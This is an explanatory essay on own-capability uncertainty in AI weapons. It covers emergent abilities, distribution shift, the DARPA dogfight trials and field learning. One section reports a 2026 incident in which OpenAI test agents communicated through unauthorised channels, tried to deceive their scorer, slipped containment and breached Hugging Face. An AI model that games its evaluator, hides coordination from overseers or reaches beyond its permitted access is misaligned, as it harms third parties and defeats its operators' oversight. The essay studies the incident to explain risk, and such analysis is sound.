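# Can states know the capabilities of their own AI weapons?

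## The claim and what it means to know a weapon

Own-capability uncertainty is a state's uncertainty about what its own weapons, rather than a rival's, can or will do. Armies have always had some of it, because weapons have often performed better or worse in war than in tests. *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (Little, Brown, November 2021) made it a public question whether artificial intelligence increases this uncertainty or turns it into a different kind of problem. The book was written by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state who had worked on nuclear doctrine as a young professor; Eric Schmidt, who had run Google and then chaired the US National Security Commission on AI; and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and a dean at MIT.

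The claim is part of a discussion of nuclear strategy. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the three argue that deterrence and disarmament both depend on some ability to predict what the other side is thinking, and that an adversary may be unable to understand the logic of an AI that is flying an aircraft or scanning for targets. They add that because AIs are "dynamic and emergent", even the powers that build or use such a weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is or exactly what it will do" when it is used.

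According to Fortune (2023), they repeated the claim in the Wall Street Journal in February 2023, writing that because each new version of AI is more complex, even its creators do not fully know what it can do. In a written statement on a US Senate website, Schmidt called coming systems "learning, imprecise, and unpredictable". One military reader, Glenn (2023), thought in *Book Review* that people who knew AI well would learn little from the book, but that its national security implications deserved consideration.

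The claim depends mostly on the adjectives "dynamic" and "emergent", which Schmidt used loosely. In The Atlantic's interview *Misinformation Is About to Get So Much Worse*, he explained "dynamic" as changing all the time and "emergent" as producing unexpected behaviour, some good and some bad, when people combine systems. Three months later, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he merged the two, saying they mean the technology "changes all the time". The two ideas are worth separating. An emergent capability is an ability or behaviour that the makers did not specify and did not predict from the parts or from smaller versions, so it may already be present, unnoticed, when the system leaves the laboratory. A dynamic system is one whose behaviour can change after its makers have tested it, through learning, updates,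 new tools or new surroundings.

### Strength, behaviour and explanation

The sentence from 2021 claims that the owner may not know how powerful the weapon is, and also that the owner may not know what it will do. Either claim can be true without the other.

Chess shows that people can know how capable a system is without being able to predict what it will do. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Kissinger described a program whose engineers taught it how the pieces move and had it play against itself for some hours, after which it used strategies found in no human record of the game. Nobody could have predicted such a program's next move, but its makers can easily establish its strength by playing it a few hundred times against opponents of known rating and publishing the score.

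A state can know what a cyber weapon will do without knowing what it will achieve. A scripted intrusion tool runs the same commands in the same order every time, but its success depends on whether the target still has the flaw it exploits. A single software patch can make the tool useless, possibly without its owner knowing. An essay from the Hoover Institution on Kissinger's AI argument points out that disclosing the nature of a cyber weapon would almost certainly end its usefulness.

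Not knowing why something works is often confused with these other kinds of ignorance. Kissinger and Schmidt's favourite example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT found by having a neural network search some 100 million compounds. According to Kissinger, the researchers know that halicin works and how they found it, but not why it works. That is a real gap, but doctors could still measure a cure rate without filling it. An explanation would let them predict results under conditions nobody has tried. Without an explanation of how a weapon works, its owner has to rely more on trials, but can still know something about its strength.

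### How a trained system differs from a programmed one

All of this depends on how people make AI systems. A programmed weapon follows rules that somebody wrote. For example, an engineer might program a fuse to fire when the radar echo and the closing speed each exceed a set value. Anyone with the source code can look up that rule and work out what the fuse will do. Large programs also behave in unexpected ways, but the instruction responsible is in the code, where an engineer can find it.

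A trained system begins as a long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Suppose the job is to tell attack drones from birds in infrared images. Engineers collect images with the right label attached to each. They feed one in, measure how far the output lies from the label, and let an algorithm shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Then they do it again, many millions of times. In symbols, training searches for parameters θ that make the average error

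(1/n) · Σ loss( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

small over n examples, where x_i is an image, y_i its correct label and f_θ the formula with its current parameters. When nobody can supply correct answers, engineers supply a reward instead, such as a point for each game won, and the algorithm shifts the parameters towards whatever earned it. The self-taught chess program came about in that second way.

Engineers write down the examples, the measure of error or reward, and the general shape of the formula, but not the behaviour. The finished file is a list of numbers and contains no rule such as "ignore birds". Training determines the system's behaviour only on the examples it covered. Given an image unlike any of those, the system still produces an answer, but nobody chose it. In a civilian example Schmidt gave a Council on Foreign Relations audience, a company sets its system to maximise revenue, revenue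 follows engagement, and outrage turns out to be the surest way to get engagement. The system ends up spreading outrage, though nobody at the company wrote a rule telling it to.

### Where the AI is

"AI weapon" can refer to several uses of AI, and what the owner doesn't know differs between them. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) distinguishes weapons that use AI from the use of AI to speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pathogens. It separately lists "out-of-theatre" systems, which predict conflicts or plan strategy.

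An AI-designed weapon is a weapon, including a cyber tool, that an AI system largely designed. The finished weapon may contain no AI. *AI and Cheap Weapons* singles out weapons whose cost lies mainly in technical expertise rather than materials, because AI systems can increasingly supply that expertise. If the owner of an AI-designed weapon is unsure what it can do, the likely reason is that, as with halicin, the design came out of a search and nobody can fully explain it.

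In an AI-operated weapon, an AI system makes some or all of the decisions about targeting, movement or firing during use. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons already offer fully automated engagement modes. Jamming pushes militaries further towards automation. Schmidt said in *AI & Drones*, an interview in Noema, that once the enemy cuts the link to the operator, a drone is useless unless it can finish the attack by itself, and that every serious military will choose drones that can.

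Military staffs also use general models for planning or cyber operations. The Belfer Center traces planning software back to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s for one job, organising the transport of personnel and supplies. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, can draft a supply plan and also look for flaws in an enemy's software, and its owner cannot list all its uses in advance. The 2021 sentence mentions only AI-designed and AI-operated weapons. A general model fits neither description well until somebody gives it a target and the tools to reach it, and its power depends a good deal on those tools.

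### Capability, reliability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can achieve under stated conditions, against a stated opponent, with stated tools and effort. People tend to leave out these qualifiers, especially the opponent, so an invented example follows.

Suppose a state tests 100 interceptor drones on a range against 100 attack drones flying among 100 decoys. In training, the interceptors' seekers learned to tell attackers from decoys by engine heat, which the decoys lack. Every interceptor goes after a real attacker, and 90 of them hit. Then the enemy puts a small heater in each decoy. The seekers can no longer tell the two apart, so about half the interceptors chase decoys. The other half still hit their targets 90% of the time. The interceptors now bring down about 45 attackers instead of 90, and about 55 get through instead of ten.

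The interceptor's software and motor have not changed, and it would score 90 again on the old range. The range result was correct, but it measured the interceptor against one particular set of decoys, and the owner had been reading it as a measure of the interceptor alone. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. In war, the enemy creates such differences on purpose. The Hoover Institution essay cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy for the view that countering an advanced technology is quicker and cheaper than developing and fielding it.

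The example also shows that own-capability uncertainty is harder to separate from uncertainty about the enemy than the definition suggested. Part of what the owner did not know was that the enemy had heaters, which intelligence officers could have reported. Even with that report, the owner would still have had to find out how the seeker responds to a warm decoy, and the answer was not in the design documents. This second gap is ignorance about one's own weapon in the strict sense.

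Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. The interceptor's reliability with the old decoys was about 90 percent. A system can have a capability without being reliable. A drone that brings down a cruise missile once in twenty attempts has shown that it can do so, but a commander should not count on it.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when several actions are open to it. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt gave the example of a computer that correctly calculates that winning a war requires letting the enemy sink one's own aircraft carrier, with some five thousand people aboard. He said a human commander would almost certainly refuse and the computer would not. The computer is capable enough, but its owner has misjudged which of several winning courses it would take. Threat analysts usually pair capability with intent, and the Federation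 of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats AI as a source of threat under the headings of capability, intent and control. For a machine, the term "propensity" assumes less than "intent", because an observer can count what a system does in a thousand similar situations without settling whether it intends anything.

### How much knowledge is enough

The 2021 claim uses the word "exactly" twice. Taken literally, the claim is true of every weapon ever built, because no artillery officer has known exactly where a shell would land. The claim is interesting only if AI leaves owners without the knowledge they need to make their decisions, and that knowledge varies from one decision to another.

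The most demanding grade of knowledge is an exact figure, such as the number of missile launchers at a base. The next is a probability with an error margin. For example, 90 hits in 100 trials support a hit rate between about 83 and 94 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, for the same kind of target on the same kind of range. The least demanding grade is a bound, which gives only a minimum or a maximum. Bounds are less precise, but some hold under a far wider range of conditions. Battery size, for instance, limits how far a drone can fly, whatever its software does.

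A commander needs to know the probability that a weapon will work against the current enemy, and the margin of error, to decide how many interceptors to fire. If each interceptor hits nine times in ten and the misses are unrelated, firing two at each attacker lets only one attacker in a hundred through. If a new decoy fools every interceptor in the same way, the misses are related and the second shot adds very little protection, so the commander also needs to know how the weapon fails. There may be no time to find this out during an attack. Schmidt described to The Atlantic a ship whose AI system reports an incoming missile that the crew cannot see and gives them 20 seconds to press a button. He doubted that anyone would decline to press it. The crew can judge the warning only if somebody has already measured the system's false-alarm rate.

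A hit rate is less useful to a head of government, who must decide whether to rely on the weapon in a crisis at all. That decision requires knowing the least the weapon will achieve and the most harm it might do without orders. A weapon can perform well on average and still have a poor worst case. In Noema, Schmidt imagined a defence that stops 97 percent of Iranian drones and missiles over the Strait of Hormuz. The remaining 3 percent could still sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, and the resulting rise in insurance premiums and energy prices would add to the damage the attacker wanted. A slip from 97 to 94 percent, which testers might dismiss as noise, doubles the number that get through. For the invented interceptor, the margin of 83 to 94 percent means that anywhere from 6 to 17 attackers in 100 get through. A president deciding whether a capital city is safe might not be able to plan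 around that range, though a gunnery officer could.

Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, recalls that Cold War arms control talks reliably tallied warheads and launchers, with surveillance to verify the tally, and Kissinger described nuclear technology as something large that "could be counted". The treaties could mostly ignore how well the missiles would work, because a limit on the number of warheads also limits the damage. Software offers no comparable object to count, so a negotiator dealing with AI weapons would want a ceiling on performance that the other side can check. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states would want to give as well as receive assurances that AI development will not upset the balance of power. A government can honestly give such an assurance only if it knows the upper limit of what its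 own systems can do. That limit is hard to establish, because one success proves that a system can do something, but repeated failures do not prove that it cannot.

### The argument in five steps

The worry that has grown out of the 2021 sentence can now be set out as an argument.

1. AI weapons have abilities that nobody specified.
2. They change after testing.
3. Testing cannot close the gap that this leaves, so the owner does not know its own weapons.
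4. That ignorance makes war or escalation likelier.
5. It also defeats the verification of arms control.

The first premise comes from the word "emergent" and the second from "dynamic". The original sentence leaves out the premise about testing, but the conclusion needs it, because otherwise an owner could simply run trials until it knew enough. Schmidt came close to stating this premise when he asked how anyone would know that a computer was right to launch a very deadly weapon, and answered, "We can't prove it." Kissinger seems to have had more faith in trials. Gizmodo reports him saying that strategic planners would have to use war games, and even actual situations, to make sure of the degree of reliability. The two remarks are compatible, because Schmidt was talking about proof and Kissinger about an estimate good enough to act on. The premise is much easier to defend as a claim about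 proof.

The Hoover Institution essay also links ignorance to war, holding that faulty assessments of relative power increase miscalculation and the risk of conflict. Kissinger went further in remarks that appear in the column *US and China must heed Kissinger's stark warnings*, saying that AI capabilities produce a level of uncertainty in which permanent peace is "probably impossible". But ignorance could lead to war through two different mechanisms, which match the two halves of the original claim and need separate evidence. The first is that a government that misjudges its strength may choose a war it should have avoided. The second is unintended escalation, in which a government misjudges how its weapon will behave and the weapon draws it into war by doing something no responsible leader ordered. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists new routes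 to unintended escalation among the likely effects of military AI.

Kissinger's own earlier argument about arms control concerned secrecy. "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons," he said in 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). That describes a state that knows what it has and hides it. The argument that a state may not know its own weapons' capabilities would apply even to a state that wanted to be candid, because its formal treaty declaration of what it has or does could be sincere but false. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* finds only one military use of AI likely to reduce tension, which is gathering information, including checking the other side's claims about its capabilities. Such checking is worth less if the side making the claims cannot know whether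 they are true.

The conclusions about war and verification could each hold without the other, and they require different degrees of ignorance. A wide margin of error around a weapon's strength might lead a government into a war it will lose. A negotiator who has a firm upper limit could accept the same margin, as long as all of it fell below that limit.

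## Capabilities the makers did not specify

The argument starts from the premise that AI weapons have abilities nobody specified. Researchers call an ability or behaviour "emergent" in at least three situations: when it appears as developers build larger models, when a system develops it in training although no designer wrote it, and when it arises only because many systems interact. Schmidt explains the word as unexpected behaviour when people combine systems, which covers only the third situation. Makers have had different amounts of warning in the three situations, and the cases below also differ in how much makers could learn afterwards.

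### Abilities that appear as models grow

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its average error on that task, the loss, falls smoothly as the model gets larger, so developers can forecast the loss of a model they have not yet built. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Typically, models score no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, beyond which scores climb steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among its examples. If military abilities emerge in the same way, a state that orders a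 model ten times larger than its last one does not know what the new model will be able to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. When they plotted the same results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

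To see how this happens, suppose a task has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds on each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p³². The last column of the table gives the chance that a tester who tries the whole task 20 times sees no successes.

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps | Chance of 20 failures in 20 attempts |
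|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 98% |
| 90% | 3% | 50% |
| 95% | 19% | 1% |
| 99% | 72% | almost zero |

When the model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, an improvement of a tenth, its success rate on the whole task rises more than twentyfold. A state would expect this jump if it had recorded the model's success on individual steps, but would be surprised by it if it had recorded only completed tasks. Real tasks are more complicated than this calculation, since a model may notice and repair a mistake, or one early mistake may spoil everything after it.

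The reply is less comforting to the owner of a weapon than to a scientist. An intrusion that gets 31 of 32 steps right still fails to get in, so a commander cares about the all-or-nothing score. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related objection, that the dispute also depends on what a score means for actual mastery of a task, not just on its mathematical form. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that a better measure would often have given a warning, but the useful ability can still arrive quickly.

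Some jumps still appear when the measure is changed, as the three had acknowledged could happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers recorded the number of correct answers, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and a score based on the squared error of all its probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the model's loss had dropped below a certain threshold. This is evidence that scoring does not fully explain the jumps, and it suggests that loss predicts when an ability will appear better than model size does.

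Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. Training starts from random parameters, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in that random start. Among models trained to add numbers, scores fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found sharp, random gains when a model learned which earlier words matter for a task. A larger model is more likely to gain the ability, but a developer who trains the same design twice may get it only once. The largest model in that study had 410 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the finding may not apply to the systems that states would care about most.

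Research on prediction has progressed since the original dispute, mostly under favourable conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews several methods. In one, researchers give smaller models extra training on a task to shift the point at which the ability appears, then fit a law to the results. In another, they use a model's loss on one set of texts to predict its loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computing power. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple curve in training compute under controlled conditions, but that noisy scores and differences in training methods frequently break the pattern in realistic settings. Models trained with similar amounts of computing power can differ widely because later training brings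 out latent abilities in some of them. The paper therefore tries to estimate the upper end of performance among models at a given level of compute, which is closer to what a negotiator needs than a forecast for one model.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual training runs would gain induction, which is roughly the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the same text. In 30 small models of identical design, a component that looks back at the previous word formed before induction appeared. The models gained induction in almost exactly the order in which they formed this component (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15 percent of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

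Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the component was useful for other reasons. The component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form, while a stricter rule that combined several signs gave none. The study is a single-author preprint, and it covers small models and named abilities whose precursors researchers already understand. A defence ministry could not use the method to look for an ability it had not thought of.

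### Tactics that no designer wrote

Training can also produce a surprising way of doing the job the designers set. In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Eight teams had spent less than a year training software agents to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight (air combat within visual range). DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven teams' agents and then an experienced F-16 pilot, five rounds to none.

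An AI agent beat a human pilot in simulated air combat with a tactic that trained pilots avoid. The agent turned head-on towards its opponent, fired its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. US training rules normally keep pilots 500 feet apart and forbid such face-offs. The rules prevent accidents, and they also matter in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

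The agents had learned by trial and error over a year of simulated fights, so their training did not teach them rules that were missing from both the simulation and the reward. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained the simulated agents on safety guidelines or combat training rules. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft by overloading its structure. The head-on attack was a good solution to the problem the designers had posed, which left out some of what a human pilot takes for granted.

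Nobody had written the tactic, but everyone involved could see how well it worked. Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses against other agents. The human pilot had watched the earlier rounds and tried evasive manoeuvres, which kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot.

It is less clear what the score measured. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Heron Systems' AI Algorithm Tops DARPA's Virtual Aerial Combat Competition*, commentators at the event pointed out that the agent had perfect information about the fight, which a real aircraft would probably not have. The pilot flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset. The DARPA programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, also confined the result to "this limited environment". *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a competing team's account, describes a detailed model of the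 F-16 and practice opponents that included expert pilots, but the environment was still a simulation of one kind of fight.

Live flights began in December 2022, when four groups of developers loaded their software into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, as saying that the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human pilot in another F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000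 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

The aircraft in the flights came no closer than 2,000 feet, while Heron's agent had sometimes passed its opponents at 100 feet. The two are not directly comparable, because the flights used different software and put real lives at risk. But developers had by then seen an unwanted tactic and knew specifically what to forbid, so they added limits that the early simulations lacked.

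Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said some of the AI agents' behaviours had differed from what the team expected. Officials refused to give the ratio of wins to losses, citing national security. The public therefore does not know how good the agents were, but this is ordinary military secrecy, and the Air Force presumably has the figures.

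A later project, Have Remy, shows how an owner can limit what an aircraft does without predicting each manoeuvre. In 2025 students at the school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade missiles, using simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, and tested at least five of them in flight against simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that most of the manoeuvres were familiar but that pilots did not recognise some of them as missile evasion. One agent banked right during a left turn and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. If an agent exceeded the safety limits, the crew took over.

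These flights have since become common. The X-62A made 27 AI-enabled practice intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine. In July, AI also flew a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. Yet Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and how far anyone could trust it in the confusion of modern war (DARPA, 2026). After six years of work, the Air Force has good evidence about close combat on a test range but much less about longer-range fights between groups of aircraft, which it wants to test next.

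### Behaviour that needs many agents

In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models with tools for working on a computer over many steps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well they could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. According to the technical report it released in August, OpenAI had expected its controls to keep the agents off the open internet and had expected agents with separate tasks to work separately.

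About 1,200 agents instead found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI gave two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research access to records of the incident.

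Most of the agents that started looking for a way around the test had tasks that its makers had unintentionally made impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. The agents assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

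The agents developed a division of labour that nobody had designed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, some of which passed on parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the rest. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so even a thorough test of a single agent would have understated what the group could do.

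The number of agents also matters because a large deployment can produce rare behavior that small tests miss. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one agent in a thousand, given an impossible task, sets up a channel that others can use. A tester who runs a hundred agents one at a time has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing this. In a run of 20,000 agents that share a network, it is practically certain, and one channel is enough for the others to join. In the actual incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. One of them started the main message board, and within a few hours more than 50 were using it.

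OpenAI's later review of its training records found that agents had already used improvised channels occasionally during training, and that rewards had reinforced the habit. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official collaboration tool. According to an OpenAI summary, the internal research model that drove most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part. No one could have told from size alone which of the two was more likely to behave this way.

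For about eight weeks, OpenAI had partial evidence of what its agents were doing but did not understand it. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced an alert to agents in the security test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, so OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents were communicating on a significant scale. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

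The attack took place between July 11 and 13. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but did not know who was responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led to an investigation, which found on July 20 that the attacking agents were OpenAI's own.

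Some details, including exact counts and motives, are uncertain and may still change. METR's team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it called often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. A small fraction of the activity was missing from its data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The main facts are more certain because OpenAI admitted them, even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation.

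### What carries over to drone swarms

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate in flight, and the worry is that it could surprise its owner in the same way. One lesson that carries over is that testing a single drone does not establish what the swarm will do.

The hundred invented interceptors from the previous section each hit their target nine times in ten. Suppose they face a hundred attackers and use a radio link to divide the attackers among themselves, but the enemy jams the link, so each interceptor picks an attacker at random. Some attackers are targeted by two or three interceptors and about 37 by none, so the swarm brings down about 60 attackers instead of 90. Testing the drones one at a time on a range would not reveal this drop, because each interceptor still hits its target 90 percent of the time.

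An engineer can calculate that loss beforehand, though, because the interceptors can do only a few things and the engineer wrote the rule for dividing the targets. OpenAI's agents could write programs, compose messages in ordinary language and use any service they could reach. They worked for days, with a great deal of computing power, on tasks that some of them could not complete by permitted means. A small drone has a battery that lasts for minutes or hours and a radio that carries a fixed set of messages, such as position and target number. It cannot send its neighbours a new plan if the message format has no room for one. The Hugging Face incident is therefore weak evidence that such a simple swarm would organise itself for a purpose its makers did not specify.

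The case of OpenAI's agents is better evidence about a swarm whose drones or command post run general models that exchange free text. Militaries might want such a swarm because it could adapt to orders and situations that its designers had not foreseen, but it would have the same open-ended communication that let OpenAI's agents coordinate. A swarm can also do harm faster than people can read its messages, whereas the agents left several weeks of records before the attack. To learn how either kind of swarm behaves, its owner would have to test the whole group at roughly full size, both with the links working and with them jammed.

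### From unpredicted to unknowable

The three kinds of case support the premise that AI systems have abilities nobody specified. They do not show that these emergent abilities are unknowable, because a maker can measure abilities in a finished system that it could not predict beforehand. Wei and colleagues claimed that the performance of small models does not reveal the abilities of a larger one, but once the larger model exists, anyone with access can give it a task and count its successes. According to the 2021 sentence, owners do not know how powerful their weapon is when they use it, but by then they have usually had the chance to test it.

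Heron's tactic surprised people, but it had a win-loss record within days. After the incident, OpenAI also built a test that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than one percent of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in one of its products. That figure describes one model family in one test and does not show that the products are safe in general. But within weeks, the company went from not suspecting the behaviour to comparing how often it occurred under different conditions. Such measurements hold only until the system changes, and the section on testing covers how much they can establish.

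Prediction still matters for decisions made before a system exists. A government choosing which model to fund cannot test the result first. If it is a matter of chance whether a training run produces an ability, even a perfect test of last year's model cannot show whether the new one will have it. This is a problem more for planners than for commanders, who use weapons that already exist.

Abilities that nobody has thought to test are the harder problem. Heron's record of 213 to 16 does not show how its agent would fly a damaged aircraft, and OpenAI's test did not score the ability to organise several hundred other agents. Nobody can count the untested abilities, so a long list of passed tests does not show how many remain.

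Reading records for anything unusual helps, because untested behaviour may already have left traces. OpenAI found improvised communication in old training runs, but by then it knew from the incident what types of behaviour to look for and had improved its methods for finding them. Searching for behaviour that nobody has yet seen would be harder.

The size of the remaining gap in an owner's knowledge depends mostly on which actions are possible for the system. An interceptor that can steer, accelerate and detonate may still combine those actions in a way its owner never imagined, but only within the range of its battery and with the explosive charge it carries. A general model with access to a network has no comparable limit, since it can write new tools or use other people's computers. An owner can be fairly sure that the interceptor has no undiscovered ability to shut down a power grid,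 but would have to think of that possibility and test for it in the general model.

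## Systems that change after they are tested

The argument's second premise is that AI weapons change after testing, so even careful measurements go out of date. A test result can become outdated because the system keeps learning in the field, its owner replaces the model, someone gives the same model new tools or more computing time, or the enemy adapts. Much of the old result still holds after some of these changes, and some are far more common than others.

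### Learning in the field

Engineers who build a static model stop adjusting its parameters at some point, save the file and copy it into every weapon. With continual learning, which means updating a model from new data after fielding, the adjustment goes on. In the notation used earlier, each new example moves the parameters a little:

θ_new = θ_old − η · (gradient of the loss on that example)

The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the small number η sets the step size. Each step is tiny, but the formula doesn't limit how far the parameters can drift over a long campaign.

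A system needs correct answers or rewards to learn from, and combat provides few of either. An interceptor that hits something destroys itself, so another sensor has to report whether the target was a real attacker. The enemy can also interfere with what the system learns. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what an adaptive system observes and so create weaknesses in how it adapts. For example, an enemy might fly harmless drones past a learning air-defence system for a month, until the system ignores that type of drone, and then arm them.

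If a weapon keeps learning after it is tested, the test describes only how it started and what learning cannot change, such as the size of the warhead or a fixed boundary in the navigation software. The state that owns it could find out somewhat more by testing the learning process, for example by running fifty copies through different simulated campaigns and measuring how much their performance differs afterwards. If all fifty still hit between 85 and 92 percent of their targets, that is useful evidence of how the copy used in war will perform, provided the real campaign resembles the simulated ones.

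Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, cite an argument by Heather Roff and David Danks that the more a weapon learns and adapts, the less the people who work with it can know about its values and preferences. Commanders therefore have a reason to avoid continual learning even where it would improve performance.

Most AI systems are static, according to Areej, and the public evidence suggests that fielded weapons are too. Two reports from Ukraine in the summer of 2026 describe drones that attacked without an operator, which does not mean that the drones changed after testing. On June 10 a report claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. A Ukrainian developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI, reportedly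 killing Russian soldiers. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

Areej, who recounts both incidents second-hand, says that neither shows a weapon adapting to battlefield data. Both incidents involve autonomy, but a drone can choose its own target using a model that has not changed since it left the factory. A drone without an antenna is poorly suited to continual learning because it cannot send home what it saw or receive new parameters in flight, and it usually blows itself up. If next month's drones behave differently, engineers have most likely retrained the model and loaded the new version. A military could be using continual learning in secret, but no public report has shown it.

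### A new model in the old weapon

Owners often replace or retrain models. The X-62A team, for example, rewrote its software repeatedly during the test flights. After such a change, the weapon keeps its name, its airframe and perhaps its manual, and earlier tests of the airframe, motor and warhead remain valid. Those tests don't directly show how the new model will make decisions, but they give the owner a baseline for comparison.

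An update that fixes one weakness may create another. Suppose engineers retrain the seekers on the invented interceptors to cope with heated decoys, and the new version relies on shape instead of heat. It hits 85 attackers in 100 in clear weather. In fog, which blurs shapes, it hits only 60, while the old version would have hit 90 against unheated decoys. Researchers call the loss of an old skill during new training catastrophic forgetting. A team that tested the update only against heated decoys in clear weather would miss the weaker performance in fog.

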